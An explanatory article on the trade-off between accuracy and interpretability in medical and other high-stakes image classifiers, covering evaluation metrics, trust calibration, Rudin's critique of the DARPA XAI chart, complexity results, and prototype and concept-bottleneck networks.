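# Accuracy and Interpretability in High-Stakes Image Classification

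## What interpretability, explanation and calibrated trust mean for image classifiers

An image classifier is a model that takes an image and returns a score for each possible label, such as "melanoma" or "harmless mole". Since the early 2010s the most accurate classifiers have been deep neural networks, which learn from labelled images instead of following hand-written rules. Researchers have trained them to read chest X-rays, classify photographs of skin lesions and find people in surveillance images. It is much harder to explain how a network reached a particular result, and a doctor who receives that result still has to decide what to do with it.

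Two lines of research address this problem. Work on interpretable and explainable AI (XAI) tries to make the models easier to understand. The older field of human-factors research studies when people rely on machines and when they should.

Both pay most attention to high-stakes uses, where a wrong output can seriously harm someone, particularly in ways that are hard to undo. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), focuses mainly on healthcare and criminal justice. Its examples of harm include people wrongly denied parole and a pollution model that rated badly polluted air as safe to breathe. The stakes depend on how a network is used, since the same design can sort holiday photographs or skin cancers.

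### From pixels to a score

The example here is a working skin-lesion classifier, whose output Ventura, Katzke and colleagues showed to members of the British public in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026). Its task is to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from ordinary moles in magnified photographs of the skin. Its developers further trained a general-purpose image network, EfficientNet-V2-S, on labelled images of lesions from a public collection.

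To the computer, a photograph is a grid of numbers, three for each pixel (red, green and blue). The first layer of the network slides small filters over this grid. Each filter multiplies a patch of neighbouring values by a set of weights and adds up the products, so that the result is large wherever the patch resembles a certain pattern, say an edge between dark and light. The outcome is a new grid that records where the pattern occurs. The next layer applies its own filters to those grids, and so on through many layers. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, later ones to textures and larger shapes. The last layer combines the final features into a single number, which Ventura and colleagues put on a scale from 0 to 100, with higher numbers for likelier melanoma. (A score of 80 does not mean that 80 in 100 such lesions are melanomas, unless someone has checked the scores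 against diagnoses.)

No one chooses the features a network learns. During training, the network scores a labelled image, and the training program measures how far the score is from the label and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Over many thousands of images, the network develops whatever features help predict the label, whether or not they have any medical meaning. For example, if doctors tend to lay a ruler beside lesions that worry them, ruler marks will predict melanoma in the training images, and the network may well learn to use them. A feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the condition itself is called a shortcut.

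To turn a classifier's score into a decision, someone has to set a threshold above which a lesion counts as suspicious. Suppose a clinic sees 100 melanomas and 900 moles, and the threshold flags 90 of the melanomas and 180 of the moles. The *sensitivity* is the share of real cases that the classifier flags, here 90%. The *specificity* is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 720 out of 900, or 80%. Lowering the threshold flags more melanomas but also more moles, so sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down. Both figures can be high even when most flagged lesions are harmless. In this clinic, only 90 of the 270 flagged lesions are melanomas, because moles outnumber melanomas nine to one.

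Sensitivity and specificity change with the threshold, so researchers often report the *AUC*, which does not. It is the probability that the classifier scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two melanomas score 80 and 40, and three moles score 60, 30 and 10. The melanoma has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of a melanoma and a mole, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. (AUC stands for "area under the curve" because it equals the area under a plot of sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold.) The classifier in the study by Ventura and colleagues reached 0.9548 on images that its developers had held back from training. That is a strong result, but a clinic can't tell from it how many melanomas the classifier will miss at the threshold the clinic uses. It also doesn't rule out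 a shortcut, because if the rulers are in the test images too, they raise the AUC just as real signs of disease would.

### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for any person to comprehend, or if its owner keeps it secret. The lesion classifier would be a black box even if its developers published every weight, because a dermatologist couldn't tell from millions of numbers why it classified a lesion as it did.

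One response is to build an interpretable model, constrained in form so that a person can follow how it reaches its output. Rudin thinks no single definition of interpretability can cover every field. For tabular data, the constraint might limit the number of variables, because people can keep only a handful of things in mind at once. For images, it might require the model to classify by comparison with known cases. She also describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to models with one or two light constraints. Researchers disagree about whether such constraints reduce accuracy.

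The other response is to leave the black box as it is and apply a separate method to the trained model to explain its output afterwards. This is called a post-hoc explanation. In medical imaging it is very often a heat map, also called a saliency map, which is a colour overlay marking the regions said to have influenced the output. It can be computed from how strongly the score responds to small changes in each pixel. *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration (2025), lists other forms, including similar example images and counterfactuals, which present a different or opposite class as the explanation.

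*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. Lago and colleagues give an example of an explanation that is faithful but implausible. A flawed classifier separates sick patients from healthy ones by using patient information in the background of the image. A heat map that highlights the background is implausible because no radiologist would look there for a tumour, but it is faithful and would alert a user to the fault. If another method applied to the same classifier highlighted the tumour, its heat map would reassure the radiologist and conceal the problem. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when decisions have legal consequences.

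Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the black box completely would be equivalent to it, and nobody would need the original. She adds that an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model produced them. For example, most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a second model could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race.

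The argument seems strongest against a second model that is meant to stand in for the first. A heat map attempts less, and an incomplete account can still be useful. Its bigger problem is that it shows a location but not how the network uses what is there. If a heat map highlights the ragged border of a mole, the network could equally be responding to the raggedness or to the colour there.

Plausibility is fairly easy to measure, for example by comparing the highlighted area with the area a radiologist has marked. Faithfulness is harder, because nobody has a readable record of the network's reasoning to compare with, so researchers test it indirectly. They may scramble the network's weights and see whether the heat map changes, since a map that stays the same cannot depend on what the network learned. They may also delete the highlighted region and see whether the score changes. *Enhancing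 Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis about text models, which face the same difficulty, points out that such tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. It treats faithfulness as an open validation problem.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it, and measuring its effect on that person requires distinguishing trust from reliance. Trust is the user's belief that the system's output can be depended on, usually measured by questionnaire, while reliance is whether the user follows the system's advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect it. For example, a radiologist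 with forty scans left at the end of a shift may follow an aid that she doubts. The survey *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI* (2023) found several experiments in which users' questionnaire answers did not match their behaviour.

Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice. Lee and See (2004) call these failures misuse and disuse in *Trust in Automation*, a widely used review of human-factors research. A common source of over-reliance is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to act on a false alarm or to miss something because the machine did not flag it.

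According to Lee and See, trust guides reliance when automation is too complex for people to understand completely, as deep networks are for almost everyone who works with them. Users then need *calibrated* trust, which is high where the system tends to be right and low where it tends to be wrong. Calibrating trust is a different aim from raising it.

Suppose a reader judges 100 images, each with a yes/no answer, using an aid whose advice is right for 80 of them. Because there are only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice gives the right one. If the reader accepts a share *p* of the correct advice and rejects a share *q* of the wrong advice, they get 80*p* + 20*q* answers right.

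| Reader | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Times the reader follows the aid | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows | 80 | 0 | 100 | 80 |
| Selective (*p* = 90%, *q* = 60%) | 72 | 12 | 80 | 84 |
| Sceptical (*p* = 70%, *q* = 90%) | 56 | 18 | 58 | 74 |
| Follows 80% at random | 64 | 4 | 80 | 68 |

The sceptical reader catches nearly all of the aid's mistakes but still does worse than someone who accepts all its advice, because there is far more correct advice to reject. Per 100 cases, each percentage point of correct advice she rejects loses 0.8 of a case, while each percentage point of wrong advice she catches gains only 0.2. A reader who rejects more than a quarter of the correct advice cannot beat this aid even by catching every error. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the limit drops to about one in nineteen.

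If a persuasive heat map raises both checking readers' trust so far that they accept all the advice, the selective reader falls from 84 to 80 and the sceptical reader rises from 74 to 80. Neither can tell good advice from bad any longer. A questionnaire would record higher trust in both, so average trust can't show whether decisions got better.

The rate at which people follow the aid is not much more informative. The selective reader and the random one both follow it 80 times, but their results differ by 16 cases. Schoeffer and colleagues show that when an aid is right 70% of the time and a person follows it 70% of the time, final accuracy can range from 40% to 100%, with 58% expected if the person follows it at random. They also show that accuracy alone can mislead. In a hypothetical example with the same aid, two explanations each raise accuracy from 50% to 60%. With one, people reject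 all the wrong advice but also much of the correct advice. With the other, they follow the aid 90% of the time and catch none of its errors.

Explanations can also make real people rely on a model more without improving their judgement. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022), lay participants decided on loan applications with advice from a model that was right in 66.7% of cases. As an explanation, some also saw the financial return the model predicted for lending and for refusing. This group tended to follow the advice more often than people who saw no explanation, especially when it was wrong, and seemed if anything worse at telling good advice from bad. Jakubik and colleagues call the findings of this 121-person pilot study preliminary.

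The analysis so far treats all errors as equal, but clinics consider some worse than others. The selective reader makes 16 errors and the sceptical reader 26, but a clinic could reasonably prefer the sceptical reader if that reader's errors are mostly needless biopsies and the selective reader's include missed melanomas.

Reliance is also hard to measure, because a reader who gives the same answer as the aid may have followed it or may have thought so already. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore counts over-reliance only when someone starts with the right answer and drops it for wrong advice, which means recording a first judgement before the advice appears. Most experiments on the subject now use this two-step design, including 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*. Schoeffer and colleagues object that people in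 many real settings make no separate judgement beforehand, and that someone who has committed to a first answer may stick to it.

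## The DARPA chart and the argument that accurate models are hard to explain

Rudin denies that an interpretable model has to give up accuracy, and she begins her argument by criticising a chart. She credits it to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals for a new programme at DARPA, the US Department of Defense's research agency. The chart plots learning performance, meaning accuracy, on the vertical axis and explainability on the horizontal axis. It shows deep learning as the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees, which classify through a series of questions that anyone can follow, as the least accurate and most explainable. Random forests (which combine the predictions of many trees), support vector machines and Bayesian networks lie in between, so accuracy on the chart falls as explainability rises.

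DARPA made the same claim in words, with some hedging. It described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability and said that the most accurate methods are often the least explainable.

### The programme behind the chart

DARPA described the problem as partly a result of AI's success. Early AI systems applied logical rules to symbols that people could more or less read, so a system could list its steps as an explanation. But those systems were expensive to build and handled real-world complexity poorly. Methods that learn their own internal representations from data worked much better but were harder to explain.

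The programme aimed to make models more explainable while keeping their accuracy high. Its intended user was someone who depends on a system's output, such as an intelligence analyst deciding which of an algorithm's alerts to pursue. DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) describes this user as an expert in the subject but not in AI, which is also true of most radiologists. Gunning and Aha write in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that users should be able to understand the systems and trust them appropriately, which is close to what Lee and See meant by calibrated trust.

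DARPA suggested several strategies. Under "deep explanation", researchers would alter deep networks to learn more explainable features, or train a second network to generate explanations of the first. Under "model induction", they would treat a trained model as a black box, observe how its outputs varied with its inputs, and infer a simpler model that approximated it. DARPA also wanted to fund interpretable models, and cited Bayesian Rule Lists, which Rudin had helped develop, as one example. It thought such models were worth pursuing even if they performed less well, so it already assumed some trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

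An evaluator would then compare the new systems with ordinary machine learning systems that had a basic interface, measuring both accuracy and the usefulness of the explanations, as on the chart.

In *Explainable AI (XAI)*, a set of DARPA slides from July 2021, Turek reviewed the programme's results and showed the chart with the label "notional", meaning that the positions on it were illustrative. The programme's user studies involved 12,700 participants, about 1,900 of them supervised by a researcher. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved users' performance only if the task was hard enough for help to matter, and were more useful when the AI was wrong. Interpreting an explanation could also take enough mental effort to make people perform worse. Turek gave no effect sizes for these findings, so it is hard to tell how much any of them matters. The finding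 that users preferred explanations is also not evidence that explanations helped them, because people may well prefer an explanation that does not improve their judgement.

Contrary to what the chart suggests, one of the technical results showed explanation making a network more accurate. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, used an explanation technique called Guided Zoom to check a network's first guess about an image. It compared the evidence behind the guess with the evidence the network had acquired in training, and corrected some of its mistakes. Accuracy rose from 82.3% to 85.0% on bird photographs, from 86.9% to 88.3% on dogs and from 87.5% to 88.9% on aircraft. The gains are modest, and the network was still a black box.

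### Why accurate image models should be hard to explain

The chart may be only an illustration, but the argument behind it is serious. Its first premise comes from the statistician Leo Breiman, who argued in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (2001) that accurate prediction generally requires complex functions and that simple, interpretable ones tend to predict less well. Decision trees were one of his main examples. A single tree is easy to read, but a random forest usually predicts better, and it may combine the votes of a hundred trees, which is too many for a person to follow at once.

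The next premise is that pixels have no fixed meaning. Each column in a table of patient records has a meaning, such as age, before any model uses it, but the pixel in row 120, column 200 of a skin photograph may show the mole in one picture and a hair in the next. Rudin often favours sparsity as a constraint for tables, but she agrees that it makes no sense for pixels, since a rule that used only five of them would be useless. An accurate image model therefore has to build its own features, which have no names.

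Those features are also hard to isolate. *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2023) contrasts the nodes of a decision tree, which people tend to find understandable, with the distributed representations of deep networks. In a distributed representation, a property such as a ragged border corresponds to a pattern of activity across many units. Each unit is also part of the patterns for other properties, so inspecting one unit reveals little.

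Features in a network also interact. If a simple model adds 3 points for asymmetry and 2 for a ragged border, asymmetry contributes 3 points whatever the border looks like. A typical network unit instead adds up its inputs, subtracts a threshold and outputs zero if the result is negative. Let *a* be 1 if a lesion is asymmetric and 0 if not, and let *b* be 1 if its border is ragged and 0 if not. A unit that computes max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) outputs 1 only when both features are present. Asymmetry adds 1 to the output if the border is ragged and nothing if it is smooth, so its contribution can't be given as a single number. Deep networks stack many layers of such units.

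Together these premises suggest that the most accurate image classifiers will be among the hardest to explain. But Breiman's premise is a generalisation from experience, so someone could still find a readable model that predicts just as well.

### What the complexity results prove

Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) formalized part of this folk wisdom in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. They asked how hard it is for a computer to answer exact questions about why a model produced a particular output. On their definition, one class of models is more interpretable than another for a given question if that question is easier to answer for the first class.

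Their models take yes/no features and return a yes/no verdict. For example, a linear model for skin lesions might give 3 points for asymmetry, 2 for a ragged border, 2 for several colours and 1 for a large diameter, and flag any lesion with at least 5 points. A small lesion with the first three features scores 7. Barceló and colleagues study four questions that someone could ask about it:

- *Minimum change*: how few features would have to differ for the verdict to change? Here the answer is one, because without its asymmetry the lesion would score 4.
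- *Smallest sufficient reason*: what is the smallest set of the lesion's features that guarantees the verdict, whatever the other features are? Asymmetry and a ragged border will do, since they give 5 points by themselves.
- *Checking a reason*: does a proposed set of features guarantee the verdict? Asymmetry alone does not.
- *Counting*: given some of the features, how many combinations of the others lead to a flag? With asymmetry present, six of the eight combinations do.

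For a linear model, a computer can find the minimum change and the smallest sufficient reason by ranking the features by their points and working down the list, which is quick even with thousands of features. A network's features can't be ranked this way because the effect of each one depends on the others. In the worst case, every known method requires something like a search through the combinations of features, and thirty yes/no features have more than a billion combinations.

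| Question | Decision trees | Linear models | Multilayer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum change | Easy | Easy | Hard (NP-complete) |
| Smallest sufficient reason | Hard (NP-complete) | Easy | Harder still (Σ₂ᵖ-complete) |
| Checking a reason | Easy | Easy | Hard (coNP-complete) |
| Counting | Easy | Hard (#P-complete) | Hard (#P-complete) |

"Easy" here means the computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-complete problem is as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe no fast general method exists for it. coNP and #P are the equivalent classes for proving that no counterexample exists and for counting solutions. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem would probably remain hard even for a machine that could solve NP problems instantly.

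Questions about networks are hard to answer because networks can express so much. Barceló and colleagues show that network units can act as the AND, OR and NOT gates of a logic circuit, so anyone can rewrite a difficult logic puzzle as a question about a network. They also find differences that the table leaves out. Exact counting is hard for both linear models and networks, but a computer can efficiently approximate the count for a linear model and, under standard assumptions, not for a network. Depth also seems to matter. On a finer scale of difficulty, and assuming an unproven conjecture, the minimum-change question is strictly harder for a certain class of networks with 36 layers than for those with 6. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) later applies this approach to combinations of several models, and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) applies it to models that add up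 a separate term for each feature.

These results support the chart's ranking of networks as harder to explain than trees or linear models, but they have no bearing on accuracy. They also make it doubtful that explainability belongs on a single axis, since counting is easier for trees than for linear models, but finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder.

Barceló and colleagues add that they analysed worst cases, so a particular trained network may be easier to question. They also do not claim to have captured what people find understandable. For example, if a linear model has a weight for each of 50,000 pixels, a computer could find the smallest sufficient reason for a decision almost at once, but a dermatologist could not use the resulting list of pixels.

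### Rudin's reply

Rudin first objects that the chart isn't based on data. Its axes have no units, and she doubts that anyone could say which experiment would produce it. She asks whether it would be fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Turek concedes the point about data by labeling the chart "notional". But DARPA also stated in words that accuracy and explainability are in tension, and whether that claim is true depends on what happens on real problems.

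Rudin reports that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well on well-prepared tables with meaningful columns. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending from more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced an alternative model with three rules. This model predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. COMPAS and the CORELS model had similar rates of true and false predictions on data from Broward County, Florida.

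Rudin notes that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would apparently be interpretable if its owner published it, so the comparison is better evidence against secrecy than against complexity. A 2018 credit-scoring competition is more relevant. The organisers asked for black boxes with explanations attached, and an interpretable model performed just as well. INSEAD's *AI Can Be Both Accurate and Transparent* (2023) bases its optimistic title on tests of a wide range of models on nearly 100 datasets.

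Rudin also thinks that interpretability can raise accuracy. She took part in a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using messy data that included free-text repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the dataset, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. But because the team could interpret its results, it found and corrected errors in the data and false assumptions about how the data had arisen, then trained again. The most accurate models from this process were sparse. A comparison on a fixed dataset, like the one the chart seems to depict, would miss that improvement.

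This benefit may not require an interpretable model, though. Rudin mentions a network that had learned a shortcut from X-ray images, relying on the word "portable", which indicates the type of machine. She grants that even a black box with an explanation attached would have exposed the problem.

She also suspects that published comparisons exaggerate the advantage of complex models. Reviewers often reject papers that report small gains, which encourages researchers to leave out strong baselines and tune their own method more carefully than the methods they compare it with.

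Rudin makes a much narrower claim about images, which is that researchers can build some forms of interpretability into a deep network without losing accuracy. Her argument does not imply that a model with three rules could classify chest X-rays. She accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision, and that the choice of algorithm matters there because the data consist of raw pixels. Her evidence is a network that compares parts of an image with parts of known examples and is about as accurate as the black box it derives from.

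### Must explanations be wrong?

If interpretable models are hard to build for images, explaining a black box afterwards looks more attractive. But Rudin argues that every such explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation model agrees with the black box 90% of the time, she argues, a tenth of its explanations are incorrect, so users can trust neither the explanations nor the black box.

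An explanation model can agree with a black box on 90% of cases and explain nothing. If the black box flags 100 of 1,000 lesions, a model that labels every lesion harmless agrees with it on the other 900. A more serious explanation model could also match the black box's outputs for the wrong reasons, like the rule about race in Rudin's reoffending example.

The 100 disagreements, however, don't have to mislead anyone, because a program can run both models on every image and withhold the explanation wherever their outputs differ. In the other 900 cases the outputs match, but the 90% agreement rate doesn't measure how many of those explanations are faithful. So Rudin's conclusion seems right for explanations of this kind, but the main reason to distrust them is that they may be unfaithful even when the outputs match.

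Rudin's argument doesn't apply to a true statement about part of a model's behaviour, because such a statement isn't meant to describe the whole. The sufficient reasons of Barceló and colleagues are statements of this kind. For example, a network might flag every lesion with a certain asymmetry and border, whatever its other features. That would be an exact fact about the network, although it leaves out how the network treats other lesions. A counterfactual can also be exact, because anyone can run the network on the altered image and see whether the verdict changes. Rudin leaves some room for such partial accounts, since she suggests renaming many explanations "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

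For networks, however, exact statements can be hard to compute. In the worst case, even checking a proposed sufficient reason is intractable. As Rudin observes, explanation methods usually rely on derivatives, which measure how the score responds to tiny changes in the input and are far easier to compute. But a derivative doesn't guarantee anything about how the score would change if a whole region of the image looked different.

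A partial explanation can also be true without answering the user's question. Rudin shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". Both may be accurate, but they look essentially the same, so neither gives a reason to believe the photograph shows a husky rather than a flute.

### Many equally good models

Why should an accurate interpretable model exist at all? Rudin offers an argument that she worked out more formally with Lesia Semenova and Ron Parr. It starts from the fact that data are finite. On a test set of 1,000 images, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about two percentage points either way, so many different models may be tied for first place as far as anyone can tell. If *L*\* is the error of the best model and ε is a small tolerance, the *Rashomon set* contains every model *f* in a chosen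 family *F* whose error *L*(*f*) is nearly as low:

R(ε) = { *f* in *F* : *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*\* + ε }

The name refers to Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

Rudin argues that if the set is large and its members make different predictions, it probably contains functions that simpler functions could approximate well, and so probably contains some of those simpler functions too. One sign of a large set is that very different algorithms reach similar accuracy on the same data.

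Breiman had already described this multiplicity of good models, under the same name, in his 2001 paper. He concluded that combining many competing models can improve accuracy. Random forests combine models this way, but the result is hard to read. Rudin would rather have experts choose a model they can read from among those that perform about equally well.

Her argument gives some reason for hope but no guarantee. A large set might consist entirely of complicated models, and if the family *F* contains only deep networks, it contains no short list of rules. The personal blog XAI Today calls the argument "merely conjecture", and Rudin presents it as a theory that may or may not hold. It is especially uncertain for images, because Rudin says the choice of algorithm makes a difference there, so the usual sign of a large Rashomon set is missing.

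Even when a simple and accurate model exists, it can be hard to find. Rudin remarks that a laptop could take until the end of the universe to check every possible rule list for a fairly small dataset. CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute, but only because its developers had proved theorems that let it skip most of the possible lists.

A published criticism of Rudin concerns this kind of effort. According to XAI Today, *Revisiting the Performance-Explainability Trade-Off* argues that deep learning has overtaken hand-crafted features because networks learn features automatically, and much faster than analysts can craft them. A team could therefore build a network quickly and use the time saved to explain it afterwards. On this view, developers have to balance accuracy and explainability against their resources, which a chart with two axes leaves out.

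Rudin acknowledges that interpretable models can take a lot of computation and expertise, and that many organisations have no one trained to build them. But she argues that when the stakes are high, an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model. That is persuasive for reoffending scores, where three rules may be enough. It is harder to judge for image classifiers, where an analyst could waste time either on a heat map that turns out to be unfaithful or on an interpretable network that turns out to be much less accurate.

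### Necessary, common or costly

Much of this dispute comes from treating three claims about the trade-off as one. The strongest is that the trade-off is *necessary*, meaning that no interpretable model could match the accuracy of the best black box. Nobody has proved this. Barceló and colleagues proved theorems about how hard given classes of models are to explain, but they didn't prove that any diagnosis requires a model from a class that is harder to explain. An equally accurate interpretable model would refute the claim for its task, and Rudin appears to have found such models for some tabular datasets.

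A weaker claim is that the trade-off is common in practice, but this depends on the data. For tabular data, the evidence suggests that the gap in accuracy is often small, although several of Rudin's examples come from her own projects. The claim is more plausible for images, but the evidence is thin because fewer researchers have tried to build interpretable networks than to explain black boxes. One of Rudin's policy proposals would add evidence by requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

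Hardly anyone disputes that avoiding the trade-off takes effort. DARPA anticipated this in 2016, when it said its evaluator might estimate the person-hours each explainable model took to build. The open question is who should do this work. Rudin's stronger proposal is that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box if an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Companies that want to sell black boxes would then have to check that no such model exists.

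## Networks built to show their reasons, from bird photographs to X-rays

Rudin's evidence that an interpretable image network can match a black box comes from photographs of birds. The usual collection, CUB-200-2011, has 11,788 photographs of 200 species, some of which differ only in a stripe on the wing or the colour of the throat. Bird identification has lower stakes than diagnosis, but in both, experts can justify an answer by pointing at details. The collection also lists attributes such as wing colour and beak shape, so researchers can use it to test networks that give reasons.

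### Matching parts of a bird to stored examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced ProtoPNet, short for "prototypical part network". Rudin was a member of the team. ProtoPNet classifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with parts of training photographs, which the team calls prototypes. It works in four steps:

1. The filter layers of an ordinary network turn the photograph into a grid of 7 × 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes roughly one patch of the image.
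2. The network measures the distance between each cell's list and each prototype, which is a list of the same length. There are ten prototypes per species, so 2,000 in all.
3. It converts the distances into similarity scores and keeps only the best match for each prototype.
4. For each species, it multiplies the similarity scores by a set of weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

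If *z* is the list in one cell and *p*ⱼ is prototype *j*, the similarity score is

*s*ⱼ = max over all cells *z* of log [ (‖*z* − *p*ⱼ‖² + 1) / (‖*z* − *p*ⱼ‖² + ε) ]

and the total for species *k* is the sum of *w*ₖⱼ*s*ⱼ over all the prototypes. The small constant ε prevents division by zero. If ε is 0.0001, a squared distance of 1 gives a similarity of about 0.7, a squared distance of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a perfect match gives 9.2. In one of the team's examples, the head of a red-bellied woodpecker scores 6.5 against a prototype head of that species and its wing scores 4.4 against a prototype wing. A user can look at both pairs of patches and see how much each added to the total.

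Training has three stages. First, the training program adjusts the features and the prototypes together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, it applies one penalty if an image has no patch close to a prototype of its own species and another if its patches are close to prototypes of other species. Next, it replaces each prototype with the nearest patch from a training photograph of the same species, so that the user can view it. Finally, it adjusts the weights, pushing towards zero those that would count resemblance to one species as evidence against another.

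The review *This looks like what?* (2025) gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable: its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its output depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes show meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but the third depends on what the network has learned and could be false.

To measure how much prototypes reduced accuracy, Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six existing networks and also trained each network without prototypes on the same cropped photographs.

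| Underlying network | ProtoPNet accuracy | Black-box accuracy | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Prototypes helped the two weakest networks and hurt the other four. The best model with prototypes scored 80.2%, and the best without them scored 82.3%. A developer would pick the best model of each kind, so the gap that matters in practice is about two points. This gap is probably not noise, because the standard deviations over three runs were no more than 0.4 points.

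The team also added the scores of three ProtoPNets and reached 84.8%, close to the 85.1% of a strong black box. This comparison is less convincing because combining three black boxes would probably have improved their accuracy too, and a user of the combined model has to look through up to thirty prototypes per species instead of ten. On uncropped photographs, another combination of three reached 80.8%, while the best published network in the team's comparison reached 86.5%.

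### Passing the image through named concepts

ProtoPNet finds its own prototypes, so the user has to work out what a matching pair of patches has in common. A concept bottleneck model instead uses concepts, which are features that people named in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) adapted this older idea to modern deep networks. The first part of the model, *g*, predicts the concepts from the image *x*. The second part, *f*, computes the label from those predictions alone, so the output is *f*(*g*(*x*)).

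Koh and colleagues tried it on the birds, with 112 yes/no attributes as concepts, and on 36,369 knee X-rays. The knee task was to grade osteoarthritis on a four-level scale from ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. In *independent* training, *f* learns from the true concepts and *g* learns separately to predict them. In *joint* training, both parts learn together by minimising

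label error + λ × concept error

where a larger λ keeps the predicted concepts closer to the human labels. The table gives the share of birds misclassified and, for knees, the root-mean-square error (a typical distance from the correct grade, on a scale from 0 to 3).

| Model | Birds misclassified | Error in knee grade |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck, joint | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Concept bottleneck, independent | 24.0% | 0.435 |
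| Black box | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Black box that also learned to predict the concepts | 16.2% | 0.425 |

On birds, the joint model is 2.4 points less accurate than the ordinary black box. The black box in the last row is arguably the fairer comparison because it had the same concept labels to learn from, and the joint model trails it by 3.7 points. On knees, the bottleneck does not hurt performance and may improve it. One version trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the black box trained on all of it.

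The knee task suits this design unusually well because radiologists use these same concepts to assess the grade. The design would be harder to apply to a task whose experts cannot list what they look for. Even when they can, someone has to label the concepts in every training image.

The design's main attraction is that a user can correct the model. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact, she can change that value and the model recomputes the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concepts with true ones. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. No radiologist took part, so the result assumes a user who knows which values to check and always corrects them properly.

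Concepts also gave some protection against shortcuts. The team pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The black box misclassified 62.7% of the birds and the joint bottleneck 48.2%. Each concept occurs in several species and therefore on several backgrounds, so the background predicts a concept less reliably than it predicts a species. But the 48.2% error rate suggests that the joint bottleneck still relied a good deal on the background.

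### When the stated reason isn't the real one

A concept can carry more information than its name suggests, which researchers call leakage. In the joint bird model, *g* passes *f* a score for each concept instead of a yes or no. Scores of 2.1 and 2.7 for "yellow chest" may both mean yes, but *f* could use the difference between them to separate two species. Joint training rewards any such signal that reduces label errors.

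Koh and colleagues' results are consistent with it. A bird model that learned the concepts first and the labels afterwards had a label error of 24.3%. Joint training cut this to 19.9% but barely reduced the concept error, from 3.4% to 3.1%. A knee model with a very small λ gives clearer evidence. Its error rose slightly when the team replaced its predicted concepts with the true ones, so *f* must have learned to use something other than what the concept names meant.

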